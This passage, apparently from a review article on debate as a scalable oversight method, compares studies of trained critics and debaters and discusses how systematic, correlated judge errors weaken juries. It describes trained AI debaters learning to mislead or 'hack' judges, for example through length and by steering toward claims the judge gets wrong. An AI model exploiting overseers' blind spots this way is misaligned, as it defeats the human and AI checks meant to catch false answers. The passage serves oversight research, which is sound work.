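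The proposer probably kept improving while the judge was rejecting its correct work because training compares several attempts at the same problem, eight in this case, and reinforces those that did better than average. Suppose the judge approves only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are right, fewer than half of its verdicts are correct. But a right solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours right solutions. In the terms used for the anti-misinformation games, a judge can become far more sceptical without losing all its discernment. Wells and colleagues tracked the share of correct verdicts, which doesn't distinguish increased scepticism from lost discernment.

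The researchers blame the rules for the critic's behaviour. The critic always gained from a rejection, had no incentive to be honest and spoke last. They suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would produce a sound game or just expose subtler problems.

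Those rules can't fully explain why the two studies differ, because Kenton's Bob was also rewarded for every rejection and, in the main experiment, also spoke last. Length is a more likely explanation. Wells's debaters could write up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) per turn, while Bob could write at most 150 words. Bob also hacked the judge when he had no word limit. The small judge may also have been easier to mislead. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B was one of the models that strongly favoured whichever argument came first.

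Kenton and colleagues instead emphasise that Wells's model had nearly mastered its problems before training began. It could already solve most of them and judge other solutions well, so a critic had little left to learn except persuasion. Kenton's team used harder problems and a more capable model, which could still improve at solving problems and finding mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but the studies differ in so many ways that only an experiment varying one factor at a time could settle it. Wells and colleagues also present their results as preliminary. The published runs used a single random seed, and the team had spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for the version without a critic.

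The evidence also conflicts on whether the critic needs training. In Kenton's preliminary runs, training with a fixed critic did no better than training without one, and the team concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. But Gould's team gained little from optimising its critic, and Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which a fixed critic may do better than a trained one. If that result holds up, a developer could keep the benefit of a critic without teaching a model to mislead judges.

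### Mistakes that every judge shares

Taking the majority of several verdicts can correct a judge's random errors. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are random, a majority of nine verdicts will be right 98% of the time. A *systematic* error is one that the judge makes every time, so repeating the question doesn't help. Kenton's eight verdicts per debate could reduce random error, but not the judge's bias toward long arguments. According to *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* (2025), both the UK AI Security Institute's safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point.

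Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata develop this concern in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), a paper about debates that narrow a large question down to a small one. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. They argue that the judge's average accuracy is not enough, because what matters is how the judge does on the worst claim a debater could present.

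Suppose a judge is consistently wrong about 1% of claims, scattered at random, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards any of 100 claims. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A judge who is right about 99% of randomly chosen claims could therefore decide most debates wrongly if the dishonest debater knows which claims the judge gets wrong. Training gives debaters many opportunities to find those claims.

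Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose a diverse jury as a remedy. The idea goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, the first of several reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. If seven people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 87% of the time. The benefit can be much greater against a debater who chooses the claim. If seven judges are each wrong about a different, random 1% of claims, the debater needs a claim that fools at least four of them. The chance that any of the 100 available claims does so is about 1 in 29,000.

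If all seven judges share the same blind spots, the chance is 63% again. AI judges seem to be closer to this case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports the correlation between judges' errors in single-model juries, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. On one benchmark, it was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. Under a standard formula for correlated votes, *n* judges with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent judges. Seven Qwen3 judges are therefore equivalent to little more than one independent judge, and seven MiniMax judges to about 1.4.

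Juries that mixed different families of models also did worse than independent judges would have. More capable judges were less biased, but they still showed some bias. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, the smallest model changed its verdict 32% of the time and the MiniMax models 12–15% of the time.

In the panels that Carro's team tested, adding judges did not significantly improve accuracy, which fits the prediction that larger juries don't help when their members share a bias. But those debaters argued for assigned statements and had no training against the jury, so the experiment measured how panels perform on average. It leaves open whether a diverse jury would judge accurately against a debater who searches for the claims it gets wrong.

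Human juries may have more varied blind spots, but picking the right jurors is difficult. Carro's team got its best results by giving confident judges more weight. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, however, judges who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time, and those with experience of debating or mystery puzzles did no better than others. When one side used a presentation trick, more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose that side, though this result was barely statistically significant (p = .048). Weighting votes by confidence might therefore work well with untrained debaters but badly with debaters who have learned to make judges confident in wrong answers.
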